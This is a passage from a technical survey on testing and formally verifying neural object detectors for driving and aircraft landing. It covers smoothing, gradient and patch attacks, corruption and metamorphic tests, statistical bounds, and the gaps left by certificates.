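For natural noise, the guarantee still depends on how well the chosen distribution matches the real one. All three noise models above treat each value independently, so they would not represent a fault that darkens a whole row of pixels. Conformal methods can allow for some mismatch. *PCA-DDReach* (2025), a paper on systems with random behaviour, applies robust conformal inference, which adjusts the limit so that the guarantee also covers real distributions that differ somewhat from the simulated one.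 This adjustment makes the set larger.

Sampling can also be combined with worst-case checks. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, draw random inputs for a classifier and run a robustness check around each one, which can search for the worst change near that input. The number of inputs required does not depend on their dimension. Liu and colleagues list combining sampling with attacks as future work for detectors.

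### Smoothing the detector

Randomised smoothing uses random noise to obtain a guarantee against every small change to the image, including an attacker's. It changes the model into a smoothed classifier, which adds normally distributed noise to many copies of the image, runs the original classifier on each, and returns the most common answer. Chiang and colleagues adapted the idea to detectors in 2020 with median smoothing, which takes the median of each box coordinate over the noisy copies. The boxes first need a consistent order, so that each coordinate is compared with its match in the other copies.

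The guarantee works because a small shift of the image changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let r be the largest allowed change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all values. For every change up to r, the new median lies between two percentiles of the coordinate on the original image's noisy copies:

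Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. With r = σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If the left edge of a box lies between 98 and 103 pixels on the middle 68% of the noisy copies, no change up to r can move its median outside that range. Random sampling is needed only to estimate the percentiles, so the confidence level accounts for the sampling error, and no share of the allowed changes is left out.

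VeriVITAL points out that the certificate applies to the noise-averaged model, not the original network. Using the certified detector therefore means running the original network on many noisy copies of each image. With 1,000 copies per image, a camera that records 30 images per second would require 30,000 runs per second.

Smoothing also gives weak guarantees against noise on every pixel, because it measures the total size r of a change across all values. Changing each of 1,228,800 values by one grey level gives r = 4.3 on the scale from 0 to 1. If σ is 0.25, a quarter of the full brightness range and already very strong noise, a radius of r = σ covers a change of only 0.06 grey levels in every value at once, or 64 grey levels in a single value.

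In 2026, Liu and colleagues compared their method with median smoothing on YOLO11x, using 50 COCO photographs and weak noise with σ equal to one-third or two-thirds of a grey level. At the weaker noise level, 98% to 99% of the detections each method certified were robust in their test. At the stronger level, 100% were robust for their method and 96% to 97% for median smoothing. The gaps to the gradient attack were slightly smaller for their method, at 0.40 to 0.54 compared with 0.44 to 0.59. The comparison does not test smoothing's main advantage, its guarantee for every change within the radius. With σ and r both at two-thirds of a grey level, that guarantee would cover changes of less than a thousandth of a grey level in every value at once.

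Liu and colleagues also argue that smoothing is impractical because it would need about 3.9 billion samples to certify a radius of 2/255. This figure depends on their choice of noise with standard deviation σ = 1/765, one-sixth of the radius. The method must then estimate a percentile that only one noisy copy in a billion exceeds. With σ = 2/255, equal to the radius, 23 samples would give an upper bound on one coordinate at 98% confidence, though a loose one. More noise reduces the number of samples, and therefore the computing time, but makes objects harder to detect.

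## What testing finds, and how it compares with proof

Random noise rarely produces an image close to the worst one in a perturbation set, so testers also search for the most damaging change, print a pattern for someone to wear, or simulate fog or a whole drive. Testing runs the detector as it would run in use, so it works even on large detectors.

Most studies measure the damage by mean average precision (mAP). Testers sort a detector's boxes from most to least confident, then calculate precision and recall at each point in the list. Precision is the share of boxes so far that match a true object, and recall is the share of true objects found so far. The average precision for a class is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over all classes. mAP@50 counts a box as a match if its IoU with a true object's box is at least 0.5. The version used with COCO averages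 over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so it gives lower scores.

### Gradient attacks

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats one update:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + η · sign(∇L(xₖ)) )

The loss L measures how wrong the detector's output is, and its gradient ∇L gives how fast the loss changes with each value in the image. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so every value moves up or down by the step size η. If a step takes a value outside the perturbation set, the projection Π moves it to the nearest allowed value. With a limit of four grey levels and a step of one, a value of 100 can rise to 104 but no higher. If the loss were linear, a single step of size ε would find the worst image. In a real detector, the gradient changes as the image changes, so the attack recomputes it at every step.

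*LipSSD* reports such attacks on the detector SSD. For a candidate that belongs to a true object, SSD's loss is essentially

L = −log p + s(d₁) + s(d₂) + s(d₃) + s(d₄)

where p is the predicted probability of the true class and d₁ to d₄ are the errors in the box's centre and size. The function s(d) is d²/2 for errors below 1 and |d| − 1/2 for larger ones. One attack raises the class term and another raises the box terms. Three more try to make objects vanish, invent objects or change their labels, which are the failures that Elboher and colleagues define as misdetection, overdetection and misclassification. The last, DAG, is an older attack from 2017.

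The test set was Pascal VOC, with 4,952 photographs and 20 classes. The attacks could change each image by a total of 3, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Spread evenly over a 300 × 300 colour image, that is about 1.5 grey levels per value. The scores are mAP@50 in per cent:

| Attack | SSD | LipSSD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.7 | 56.6 |
| Class | 1.8 | 16.6 |
| Box | 2.6 | 33.2 |
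| Vanish | 2.2 | 37.4 |
| Invent | 1.9 | 41.4 |
| Relabel | 1.2 | 52.0 |
| DAG | 0.0 | 25.7 |

Every attack makes the standard detector nearly useless. LipSSD, whose layers limit the effect of small changes, is more robust, but its score without an attack is much lower. Its score under attack also depends heavily on which attack is used. A tester who tried only the relabelling attack would report 52.0%, but the class attack shows that the worst case is 16.6% or lower.

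The choice of attack can reverse the ranking of two detectors. The same study trained SSD and a variant of LipSSD on images altered by the class and box attacks, then tested both with a larger budget of 5. SSD did slightly better against the two attacks used in training, scoring 16.8% on the class attack compared with the variant's 13.2%. The variant did better against the other four, scoring 53.7% on relabelling compared with SSD's 38.4%. Testing a detector only with the attacks it trained on can therefore overstate its robustness.

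Some attacks instead make the detector take longer to process an image. None of the robustness properties defined earlier covers this failure.

### Printed patches

An attacker on the street cannot adjust every pixel that a car's camera records, but can wear a printed pattern. To design one, the attacker simulates its appearance in many photographs:

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · T(P)

The mask M is 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere, and P is the pattern, which T resizes, rotates and brightens at random. The attacker adjusts P by gradient steps until the detector's confidence is low on average over all the photographs and transformations. A patch is limited in area but can change the pixels it covers by any amount, so a proof that covers noise up to ε does not cover patches.

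*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tested patches on seven detectors and two image collections, INRIA and COCO. With the patches pasted onto people in the images, mAP was below 45% in every configuration, and in the published examples the boxes around the people disappeared. The 45% figure is hard to interpret without the score for the same images before the patch, because a detector can score lower than that on ordinary photographs. For instance, YOLOv5 scored 28.9% on unaltered COCO images in another study, which used the strict COCO version of mAP. The paper also demonstrated the patches physically, which is a harder test because printing, distance and lighting all alter the pattern.

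A patch can be dangerous even if it defeats a detector only some of the time. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports results for an earlier patch method, T-SEA, against five versions of YOLO on seven driving datasets. Averaged over the datasets, the attack succeeded 40% to 46% of the time, and mAP under attack was 48% to 52%. An accuracy measure such as mAP is a poor guide to how often an attack succeeds. The attack succeeded most often against YOLOv3, at 46%, but mAP was lowest for YOLOv4, at 48%, where the success rate was 44%. YOLOv3's mAP was 52%.

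### Corruption benchmarks

Corruption benchmarks imitate common problems such as fog, blur and sensor noise. Michaelis and colleagues built one for detectors in 2019. It applies 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths each, which makes 75 altered copies of every test image. The scores of standard detectors fell to as little as 30% to 60% of their original values.

A simple model of fog mixes each pixel value x with the brightness A of the fog:

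x′ = t · x + (1 − t) · A

where t is the share of light that gets through. With t = 0.5 and A = 200, a pixel value of 100 becomes 150 and one of 180 becomes 190, so the contrast between them halves from 80 grey levels to 40. The first pixel changes by 50 grey levels, whereas the noise proofs for detectors cover one grey level or less. Corruption tests therefore examine much larger changes than those proofs do, but only at a handful of settings.

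*Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) applied Perlin noise, a smooth, cloud-like pattern from computer graphics, to 999 COCO photographs of vehicles. The mAP of YOLOv5 fell from 28.9% to 16.4%, which is 57% of its original value. The study treats the pattern as an attack, so the result is only weak evidence about real fog.

It also tested a repair, a second network that removes noise before detection. This raised mAP@50 from 27.8% to 30.8%, still far below the original 48.6%. At a stricter IoU threshold of 0.75, the score fell slightly, from 16.8% to 16.0%. The repair apparently recovered some objects but made the boxes less exact.

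### Metamorphic tests

All of these scores need a true box for every object, and people usually have to draw it. Metamorphic testing avoids this by comparing the detector's outputs on two images that differ by a known change. If a tester mirrors an image of width W, the box [z₀, z₁, z₂, z₃] should become

[W − z₂, z₁, W − z₀, z₃]

When an image 640 pixels wide is flipped horizontally, a box that runs from 100 to 200 should move to 440 to 540. Suppose the detector instead places it at 460 to 560, with the correct top and bottom edges. Its IoU with the expected box is 80/120, or 0.67, so the test passes at τ = 0.5 and fails at τ = 0.7. The test doesn't need labelled images, but it cannot expose an error that the detector makes in both images, so it passes a detector that misses the same pedestrian in both.

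*Specification Based Testing of Object Detection for Automated Driving Systems via BBSL* (Tanaka, Aoki and colleagues, 2023) describes several relations that others have used to test detectors. An object found in one video frame should also appear in a later frame, and an object found in a photograph should also be found in a synthetic version of it. Wang and Su's MetaOD (2020) pasted extra objects into photographs and checked whether the detector's other boxes stayed the same. It found tens of thousands of failures in four commercial services and four public models.

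Robustness to faint noise is also a metamorphic relation, in which the boxes should not change. Relations such as mirroring are harder to prove because one query has to contain two runs of the network. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's new specification language, released in 2026, allows such queries. Two benchmarks that exist only in the new language, monotonic and isomorphic ACAS Xu, appear from their names to compare runs of the small collision-avoidance networks. α,β-CROWN settled all 100 of their problems, proving 46 and finding counterexamples for 54. The competition's detector benchmarks also exist in the old language, so they still concern single runs.

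### Specification-based tests

A driving system acts on the box, so the direction of an error can matter more than its size. Tanaka and colleagues wrote driving rules in a formal language for boxes and tested whether the predicted box leads to the same decision as the true one. Under one rule, the car must stop if a vehicle's box reaches the bottom 100 rows of a 375-row image, where nearby vehicles appear.

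Suppose the true and predicted boxes have the same left and right edges and both start at row 150, but the true box extends down to row 280 and the predicted box only to row 270. Their IoU is 120/130, or 0.92, which passes any usual threshold. But only the true box reaches the bottom 100 rows, which start at row 275, so a car relying on the predicted box would drive on.

They applied this rule to a YOLOv3 detector on 349 photographs from KITTI, a driving dataset, with 2,736 vehicles:

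| Correct decision | Vehicles | IoU of at least 0.6 | Right decision | IoU of at least 0.6 but wrong decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | 569 | 432 | 438 | 28 |
| Do not stop | 2,167 | 1,748 | 2,089 | 4 |

Overall, the detector led to the right decision for 92.4% of the vehicles, while 79.7% passed the IoU test. Wrong decisions were more common in the dangerous cases, where the car should have stopped. There the decision was wrong for 131 of 569 vehicles (23%), compared with 3.6% of the others. The detector also failed the IoU test in all but 28 of those 131 cases. A proof that IoU stays above 0.6 would not have ruled out the wrong decision in those 28.

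This rule would be easier to verify than IoU for a network that outputs the box's edges directly. "The lower edge is at row 275 or below" is a single linear inequality, which a linear program can check on a star set without bounding any products or quotients.

### Simulated scenarios

Scenario testing describes a situation, such as merging into another lane at low speed, by parameters like distance, speed and light. A simulator produces the camera images and exact ground-truth bounding boxes, and it can repeat a near-collision as easily as a drive on an empty road. If the simulated car also responds to the detector's output, the test can show something that a proof about one image cannot: whether a missed pedestrian leads to a collision or the detector corrects the error in the next frame, in time to avoid one.

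LARD, the runway dataset behind several of the proofs described earlier, is a simpler case, with single images from flight simulators. *LipSSD* reports mAP@50 scores of 95.1% for SSD and 96.5% for a second detector, FCOS, on the test set of about 52,000 images. Gradient attacks on a random sample of 1,000 of these images, each 1024 × 1024 pixels, reduced the scores to between 1.6% and 16.0%, so the high averages on simulated approaches did not indicate robustness. FCOS scored 16.0% under the class attack and 2.2% under the box attack.

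These attacks could change an image by a total of at most 1, or 0.14 grey levels per value if spread evenly. Cohen and colleagues proved that their own runway detector withstands noise of roughly this strength on many images. The two results are compatible because their network was different and much smaller. The attacks were also less restricted than the noise in the proof, since a total change of 1 is enough to turn a single value from black to white.

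A simulator can itself be a neural network, which makes it possible to prove properties of scenarios. One competition benchmark contains a network that generates a camera image of a vehicle ahead and a second network that evaluates the image. One of the five inputs sets the distance to the vehicle, and the others control the surroundings. α,β-CROWN proved eight of the 21 properties and refuted 12. Such a proof covers a continuous range of distances and surroundings, whereas a simulation run covers one combination. The proof applies only to images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may record others.

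### What a passed test suite supports

If a detector fails on a share p of the images from some distribution, the probability that n independent trials show no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 1,000 passed trials the failure rate is at most 0.3% at this confidence, and after a million it is at most three in a million. A single failure among the n trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n. Testers would need 300 million independent images without a failure to show that the rate is at most one in 100 million.

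By this rule, direct testing needs few samples to support a modest guarantee about one yes-or-no property. The probabilistic method of Liu and colleagues uses 37,000 samples per object to establish, with 98% confidence, that the detector misses the object in at most 2% of the noisy images. Running the complete detector on 194 random images without a miss supports the same statement, because 0.98¹⁹⁴ is just under 0.02. Their method also produces a set of outputs on which engineers can check many properties at the same confidence, whereas each further property tested directly on the same images adds to the chance of error.

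The limit holds only for the distribution that the trials came from. Testing a detector on a thousand noisy copies of one photograph supports a claim about noise on that photograph, and testing it on photographs taken in sunshine gives no evidence about fog. The trials must also be independent, which successive frames of a video are not. If a car films the same pedestrian for ten seconds at 30 frames per second, the 300 frames are closer to one trial than to 300. Developers also lose independence when they retrain a detector on its failures and rerun the same tests. The detector then passes partly because they fitted it to those images, so they need new images.

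A valid limit on the average can still hide poor performance in some cases. In the stopping test, only a fifth of the vehicles required a stop. Testers who care about those cases have to sample them separately and apply the rule to each group.

### Coverage criteria

Software engineers often record which lines of a program their tests execute. DeepXplore (Pei and colleagues, 2017) adapted this idea to neural networks as neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a chosen level.

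The two-input network used earlier to compare set methods, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), shows how weak this criterion can be. The single test x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 0 activates both ReLUs, so it reaches 100% neuron coverage. The output is 1, which satisfies the property y ≤ 1.8, but the property fails at x₁ = 1, where y = 2.

A stricter criterion would require a test for every combination of active and inactive ReLUs. The inputs (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5), (0, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0) meet this criterion, with outputs of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. All four tests pass even though the property is false. The exact star method covers the same four combinations but checks every point in each, so it finds the violation. A detector has far too many combinations for tests to meet the stricter criterion.

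The evidence suggests that neuron coverage is a poor predictor of failures. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) generated test suites with different levels of coverage and found that those with higher coverage exposed fewer defects and contained images that were less natural. They did not test object detectors, but there is little reason to expect coverage to predict failures better in networks with many more neurons and outputs.

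Criteria based on the task look more promising. Tanaka and colleagues suggest recording which positions in the image and which conditions of the driving rule the tests have reached. Testers could then see that a suite without any vehicle near row 275 is incomplete. Tanaka and colleagues had not yet tested the idea, and they say it is unknown how many test cases, and what kind, would be enough.

### Attacks and proofs on the same question

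Attacks and proofs become directly comparable when both address the same perturbation set. Robust accuracy is the share of test images on which the detector is right throughout that set. If a verifier proves the property for P of N images and an attack finds counterexamples for A of them, then

P/N ≤ robust accuracy ≤ 1 − A/N

The distance between the limits is the share of images with neither a proof nor a successful attack. Proofs alone leave the upper limit at 100%. Attacks alone leave the lower limit at 0, so the attack results for LipSSD, which come with no proofs, show only that its worst-case mAP@50 on Pascal VOC is between 0 and 16.6%.

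Four sets of results on detectors include both proofs and attacks, or a search that can return either:

| Detector and change | Queries | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Robust share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digit detector, noise | 680 | 240 | 240 | 200 | 35–65% |
| Competition YOLO network, noise | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 | 92–100% |
| CCTSDB-YOLO, two free numbers | 39 | 11 | 28 | 0 | 28% |
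| Small YOLOv3, brightness | 50 | 42 | 8 | 0 | 84% |

The digit row combines results from two methods compared by Elboher and colleagues. The interval method produced the most proofs, and the added layers found the counterexamples. The added layers alone would give a wider range, 27% to 65%. The queries mix several noise levels, so the range describes the whole set of queries and is not a robust accuracy at a single ε. When few numbers can vary, as in the last two rows, the lower and upper limits are equal, so the robust share is known exactly.

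A counterexample found at one noise limit also holds at any higher limit, and a proof holds at any lower one. At τ = 0.7, Elboher and colleagues proved the traffic-sign detector robust on 55 of 100 images at ε = 0.0001 and found counterexamples on 58 at ε = 0.01. At most 42 images can be robust at the higher limit, so at least 13 of the 55 stop being robust between the two limits.

The same comparison works for a single image. The lowest IoU that an attack reaches is an upper limit on the true minimum, and a verifier's bound is a lower limit. If an attack reaches 0.62 and the verifier guarantees 0.49, the object may or may not stay detected at τ = 0.5. At τ = 0.7, the attack has shown that it does not, so there is no need to run the verifier for that threshold.

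*SDP-CROWN* (2025) uses PGD in this way for image classifiers, to find the range of perturbation sizes in which a proof is still possible. It plots the attack's limit and the verifier's limit against perturbation size. For the largest network, the bounds from α-CROWN fell far below the attack's results as the perturbation grew. A tighter bounding method closed much of the gap with the attack unchanged, so that part of the gap had come from loose bounds, and the attack's limit had been closer to the network's true robustness.

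### When the attack is too weak

Many verifiers begin with an attack, because a counterexample ends the query. Even a basic attack disproves most false properties. The basic tool SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples with PGD on the benchmarks for which it has results, and α,β-CROWN found 1,042 on the same ones. These counts exclude SoundnessBench, the benchmark with hidden counterexamples. Most of the counterexamples came from one collection of small sentence classifiers, but each tool also found 33 on CIFAR-100.

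On SoundnessBench, SuperSimple found no counterexample in 60 problems, while α,β-CROWN found 45. SuperSimple also proved 11 properties, so the robust share could be between 18% and 100% based on its results. α,β-CROWN proved 14, which with its counterexamples narrows the range to 23–25%. Someone who relied only on SuperSimple's failed attacks could have mistaken a set of mostly false properties for true ones. Attacks of the same type can also differ in strength. The tool n2v, whose search includes PGD, found 14 of the hidden counterexamples.

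The two-input network shows one way PGD can miss a violation that is easy to find by other means. Suppose a tester uses PGD to try to refute y ≤ 1.8, starting at x₁ = −0.5, x₂ = 0. Both ReLUs are inactive there and the gradient is zero, so the attack never moves. This happens for a quarter of all possible starting points. From any other start, PGD climbs to y = 2 and refutes the property. Ten random starts would all fail only about one time in a million, which is why testers restart their attacks. In a deep network the flat or misleading regions can be far larger, and a tester cannot tell how many restarts are enough. Branch and bound does not depend on the gradient, and each part of the input set where it cannot prove the property is a smaller region to search for a counterexample.

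An attack and a proof can also appear to contradict each other when an output lies almost exactly on the threshold. A verifier usually assumes exact arithmetic, while a computer rounds every result, and different software can round differently. In 2026 the organisers adopted a rule for such cases, which Ladner and colleagues describe. The submitted image must lie exactly within the perturbation set, and the organisers run the network on it in one fixed software environment. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the image still earns its points, but the counterexample does not count against another tool's proof.

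Testing can expose errors in the verifier as well as in the detector. ACT, another tool in the competition, runs the network on sampled inputs and checks that each output lies within the bounds it computed. An output outside the bounds reveals a mistake in ACT. Even if every sampled output lies within them, the bounds may still be wrong for inputs that ACT did not sample.

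## What a certificate leaves out

A verifier can prove that a detector keeps its box on the runway in one image under every change in the perturbation set. The detector may still fail to detect the runway a second later, because the proof does not cover the next camera frame or fog thicker than the set allows. The computer on board may also round numbers differently from the verifier, in which case the proof may not hold for the detector as it runs in flight. Even a box that stays in place can give the autopilot a wrong distance.

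### Changes larger than faint noise

Cohen and colleagues do not state the scale of the pixel values in their runway proofs. Nearly all the runway images passed at a limit of ε = 0.0004. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, this limit is about a tenth of a grey level. If they run from 0 to 255, it is 0.0004 of a grey level. On either scale, the set contains only one ordinary 8-bit image, the original, because any other differs from it by at least one grey level in at least one pixel value.

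The set still covers some real changes, because Cohen and colleagues resized their photographs to 256 × 256 pixels. If each new pixel averages a block of 8 × 8 old ones and the software does not round the averages, a limit of a tenth of a grey level allows the 64 old values in a block to change by a total of about 6.5 grey levels. By comparison, the fog in the earlier example changed a single pixel by 50 grey levels.

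A large change can nevertheless form a small set if few numbers describe it. The fog formula mixed each pixel value with the brightness A of the fog. With α for the share of fog, it becomes

x′ = x₀ + α(A − x₀), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 0.5

Uniform fog can be represented by a star set with the clear photograph as its centre and a single direction, the difference between a uniformly grey image and the photograph. The set includes changes of 50 grey levels or more, but only one number varies. Real fog is harder to encode because it hides distant objects more than near ones. Each pixel fades at its own rate, so the verifier needs the distance to whatever the pixel shows.

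Proofs already cover large changes in brightness. Brückner and colleagues proved 42 of 50 runway detections robust to brightness changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 grey levels. In one of their counterexamples, a YOLOv3 model's box has an IoU of 0.89 on the original runway image but 0.11 on the perturbed one.

For their contrast proofs, Cohen and colleagues print a formula that multiplies the image by a factor of at most 0.2, which would leave it nearly black. They presumably meant to multiply by one plus that number. On that reading, the contrast change of 0.01 at which 82.5% of the runway images passed moves a pixel value of 200 by two grey levels.

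### Moving the camera

A sideways shift by a fraction t of a pixel also fits a star set. With linear interpolation, each new value is a mixture of two neighbours:

x′ᵢ = (1 − t)xᵢ + t·xᵢ₊₁, with 0 ≤ t ≤ 1

The set's centre is the original image, and its only direction is the difference between the image shifted by one pixel and the original. At an edge where a value of 50 meets a value of 200, one pixel changes by 150 grey levels. The true box also moves by t.

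Rotation is harder to handle because points move along curved paths. A point 100 pixels from the centre moves 1.7 pixels when the image turns by one degree. A verifier has to divide the range of angles into small parts and add an error term to each.

The competition's camera-movement benchmark uses a cruder encoding. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, the benchmark's designers project a dense cloud of points onto a 32 × 56 pixel image for each camera position, then record the lowest and highest value of each pixel. These ranges don't record how pixels vary together. If thin stripes alternate between 50 and 200 from one pixel to the next, a camera shift brightens the dark pixels by as much as it darkens the bright ones, so two neighbours always add up to 250. Separate ranges still allow every pixel to be 50 at once, which no shift can produce.

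The allowed movements are also tiny, for example 0.00001 metres forwards or backwards, or a turn of 0.00025 degrees either way. Covering one metre of movement would take 50,000 sets of this size, and covering one degree would take 2,000. The networks classify 20 kinds of indoor object, so the benchmark has no bounding boxes that would have to move as the view changes.

### A few pixels, or a patch

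Another kind of set allows any change, but only to a few pixels. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) verifies image classifiers against such changes. A 28 × 28 image offers about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five pixels, so a verifier cannot check every choice separately. The set is also not convex. For example, if only one pixel may change, the midpoint between two images with different changed pixels has two changed pixels and falls outside the set.

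In its basic form, the verifier uses linear bound propagation to get a linear lower bound on the correct class's lead, then calculates how much each pixel could lower that bound. Suppose the bound is 10 on the original image and the four most harmful pixels could lower it by 4, 3, 2 and 1. If two pixels may change, the lead is at least 10 − 4 − 3 = 3, which proves robustness. If four may change, the bound falls to 0, which is too low to prove robustness.

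When the bound fails to settle a problem, FOCUSBRANCH divides it according to where the changed pixels lie. One subproblem might require at least two of the five changed pixels to come from a chosen group, which excludes some of the most harmful combinations and so raises the bound. FOCUSBRANCH sends any subproblem still undecided after all such divisions to an exact solver. With five changed pixels, Deng and colleagues proved 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for the strongest earlier method. The largest images were 32 × 32 pixels, and none of the networks was a detector.

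A printed patch changes more pixels, but they are next to each other. For a patch at a known place, the set is a box in which the covered pixels can take any value and all the others stay fixed. A 5 × 5 patch on the competition's 52 × 52 YOLO network has only 75 free values, but the patch can be in 48 × 48 = 2,304 places, and each needs its own proof. At five minutes per proof, one image would take eight days.

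*ObjectSeeker* (2022), a defence for detectors, avoids this search by running the detector on several partly covered copies of the image, chosen so that at least one hides the whole patch wherever the attacker puts it. If the detector finds the object in that copy, the patch cannot make the object vanish from the combined result. The guarantee applies to the detector with this covering step, not to the detector alone.

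### Images that nobody checked

A local certificate covers only images close to one given image, and no useful detector can be robust around every image. Pixel values in a photograph with a pedestrian and one without differ by at most 255 grey levels, so the first can be turned into the second in 255 steps that each change any pixel value by at most one level. A correct detector reports a pedestrian in the first photograph and none in the second, so its answer must change between two consecutive images. Around those two images, the detector is not robust to a change of one grey level.

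Global properties need either exceptions, such as for images on which the network has low confidence, or a precise description of the inputs that matter. Such a description is easy to write for networks with few inputs. The ACAS Xu proofs, for example, cover whole ranges of distance, angle and speed. Another benchmark in the 2026 competition involves verifying a safety property over a control system's entire state space, which has between two and six dimensions.

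Nobody knows how to write a formal description of the camera images that a rule should cover. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, by Cai, Fan and Bak, gives the example of a rule that every image with a car five metres ahead should lead to the prediction "five metres". Those images vary with the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road, and no formula specifies them all.

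A certificate covers a single image, but engineers can estimate what share of all images from a source would be certified by running the verifier on a random sample. Brückner and colleagues proved all 50 of their runway detections robust to brightness changes of up to 0.1. With 95% confidence, at least 94% of similar images would pass the same proof. For changes of up to 0.3, the 95% confidence interval for that share is 71% to 93%. The statistical uncertainty comes only from the choice of images, because each certificate covers every brightness change in the range for its image.

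Brückner and colleagues sampled images that the network already handled correctly, so the share doesn't account for runways that the detector misses in unperturbed images.

When a system has several networks, the share of images that pass for each network can be higher than the share that pass for all of them. For their two-network landing system, Cohen and colleagues find the brightness limit at which 80% of the images pass for each network, then take the smaller limit. If the two networks fail on different fifths of the images, only 60% pass both. The combined system therefore needs certificates for both networks on the same images.

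Engineers could also run a verifier on each new frame during operation, but speed is one obstacle. The brightness proofs for the small YOLOv3 took 191 seconds on average, during which a camera with 30 frames per second would record 5,730 images. Another is that nobody knows the true box during a flight. A verifier on board can compare the perturbed boxes only with the detector's own answer, so it can show that the answer is stable but not that it is right.

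Cohen and colleagues suggest a separate safety net for the distances at which their detector was unstable. They do not specify how far away the detector has to be stable, or at what IoU threshold. Without those requirements, we can't tell which missing certificates matter.

### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but a computer's rounded result can depend on the order of the steps. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 0.9 rounds to 16,777,216. A computer that calculates

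16,777,216 + x − 16,777,216

from left to right with x = 0.9 therefore returns 0. If it subtracts the two large numbers first, it returns 0.9. A proof that the output always exceeds 0.5 for x between 0.8 and 0.9 is correct in exact arithmetic and wrong for the first program.

Trained networks rarely contain numbers this extreme, and a rounding error in one 32-bit step is usually less than a ten-millionth of the value. Rounding is therefore unlikely to invalidate a detection proved with an IoU of 0.6 at τ = 0.5. The danger is greater when developers compress a network for a small onboard computer. Storing weights between −1 and 1 in 8 bits can change each weight by up to about 0.004. For a neuron that adds 1,000 inputs of size 1, the total error can reach 3.9. Because compression changes the network, the compressed version needs its own proof.

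A verifier can protect its own calculation from rounding errors by rounding outwards, which means rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. For example, 1/3 might become the interval from 0.333 to 0.334. PyRAT's developers report that their tool is sound in this sense for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor.

*No Soundness in the Real World* shows that a certificate can fail for the deployed network, because bounds on the network's exact output need not contain its rounded output. The study used networks that detect the order or precision of the calculations and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier it tested was vulnerable to them. Because these networks were designed to deceive verifiers, the result is little guide to how often rounding invalidates the certificate of an ordinary network. The problem matters when a network's developer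 has a reason to deceive the person who verifies it.

One answer is to verify the program code instead of the mathematical network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight general software verifiers on neural network code. On average, they solved 11% of the problems correctly and gave wrong answers on about 3%. The largest networks tested had 170,000 parameters, far fewer than a practical detector has.

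Rounding also caused problems in the competition, where earlier rules accepted counterexamples slightly outside the permitted inputs. Suppose a network computes y = 10x, the input x may be at most 0.1, and the property is y ≤ 1. The property is true, and one tool could prove it. But with an input tolerance of 0.0001, another tool could submit x = 0.10005 as a counterexample, since it gives y = 1.0005, and both answers would be defensible.

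The 2026 rule prevents this contradiction by removing the tolerance on the input. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the software they use to check counterexamples also rounds numbers, so a case very close to the boundary could give a different result elsewhere.

Ordinary programming errors are a separate risk. Eight of the thirteen tools in 2026 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a required counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such answer, NeuralSAT had 94, and a new tool called Agate had 955. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The counts show that a tool's answer can be wrong even if its published method is correct, but they do not measure false proofs, because they include missing counterexamples.

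Problems with known answers, such as the networks built from 3-SAT formulas, can expose these errors. Verifiers would offer stronger protection if they recorded their proofs in a form that a small, separate program could check step by step. The organisers name this as a long-term goal. A user would then have to trust the checker, which is much simpler than the verifier.

### From a stable box to a safe vehicle

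A driving system may estimate the distance to a car from the height of its box. If the camera's focal length is f pixels and the car is H metres tall, a box h pixels high means a distance of

d = fH/h

With f = 1,000 and H = 1.5, a box 50 pixels high corresponds to a distance of 30 metres. A box with the right width but half the height has an IoU of 0.5 with the true box, so it passes at τ = 0.5, but the system would estimate 60 metres and brake too late. A refuted robustness property does not necessarily lead to a collision, because the next frame may correct the error.

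*Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) proves a property closer to what a vehicle needs. Its method returns a set of camera poses, each with three coordinates and three angles, that is guaranteed to contain the true pose. The method uses no neural network and relies on a target of known shape, such as the number painted on a runway.

Before the flight, the method divides all possible poses into small ranges and computes every pixel the target could cover in each range. When the camera takes an image, the method discards the ranges that could not have produced that image, then uses the positions of the target's corners to narrow the rest. The proof applies to that particular image, so nobody needs to have checked it in advance.

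The team tested the method on 100 simulated landing images for each of three targets. The true pose was always in the computed set. With the runway number "30" as the target, preparation took 1.86 hours, and each image then took 2.8 seconds on average. An aircraft landing at 70 metres per second would travel almost 200 metres in that time.

The set was on average 0.16% of the original volume of poses. Because that volume has six dimensions, each range would still be about a third of its original width if the method narrowed all six equally. On 138 real images of a warning sign, the set again always contained the true pose. It took up 5.5% of the volume for raw images and 1.2% after simple noise removal.

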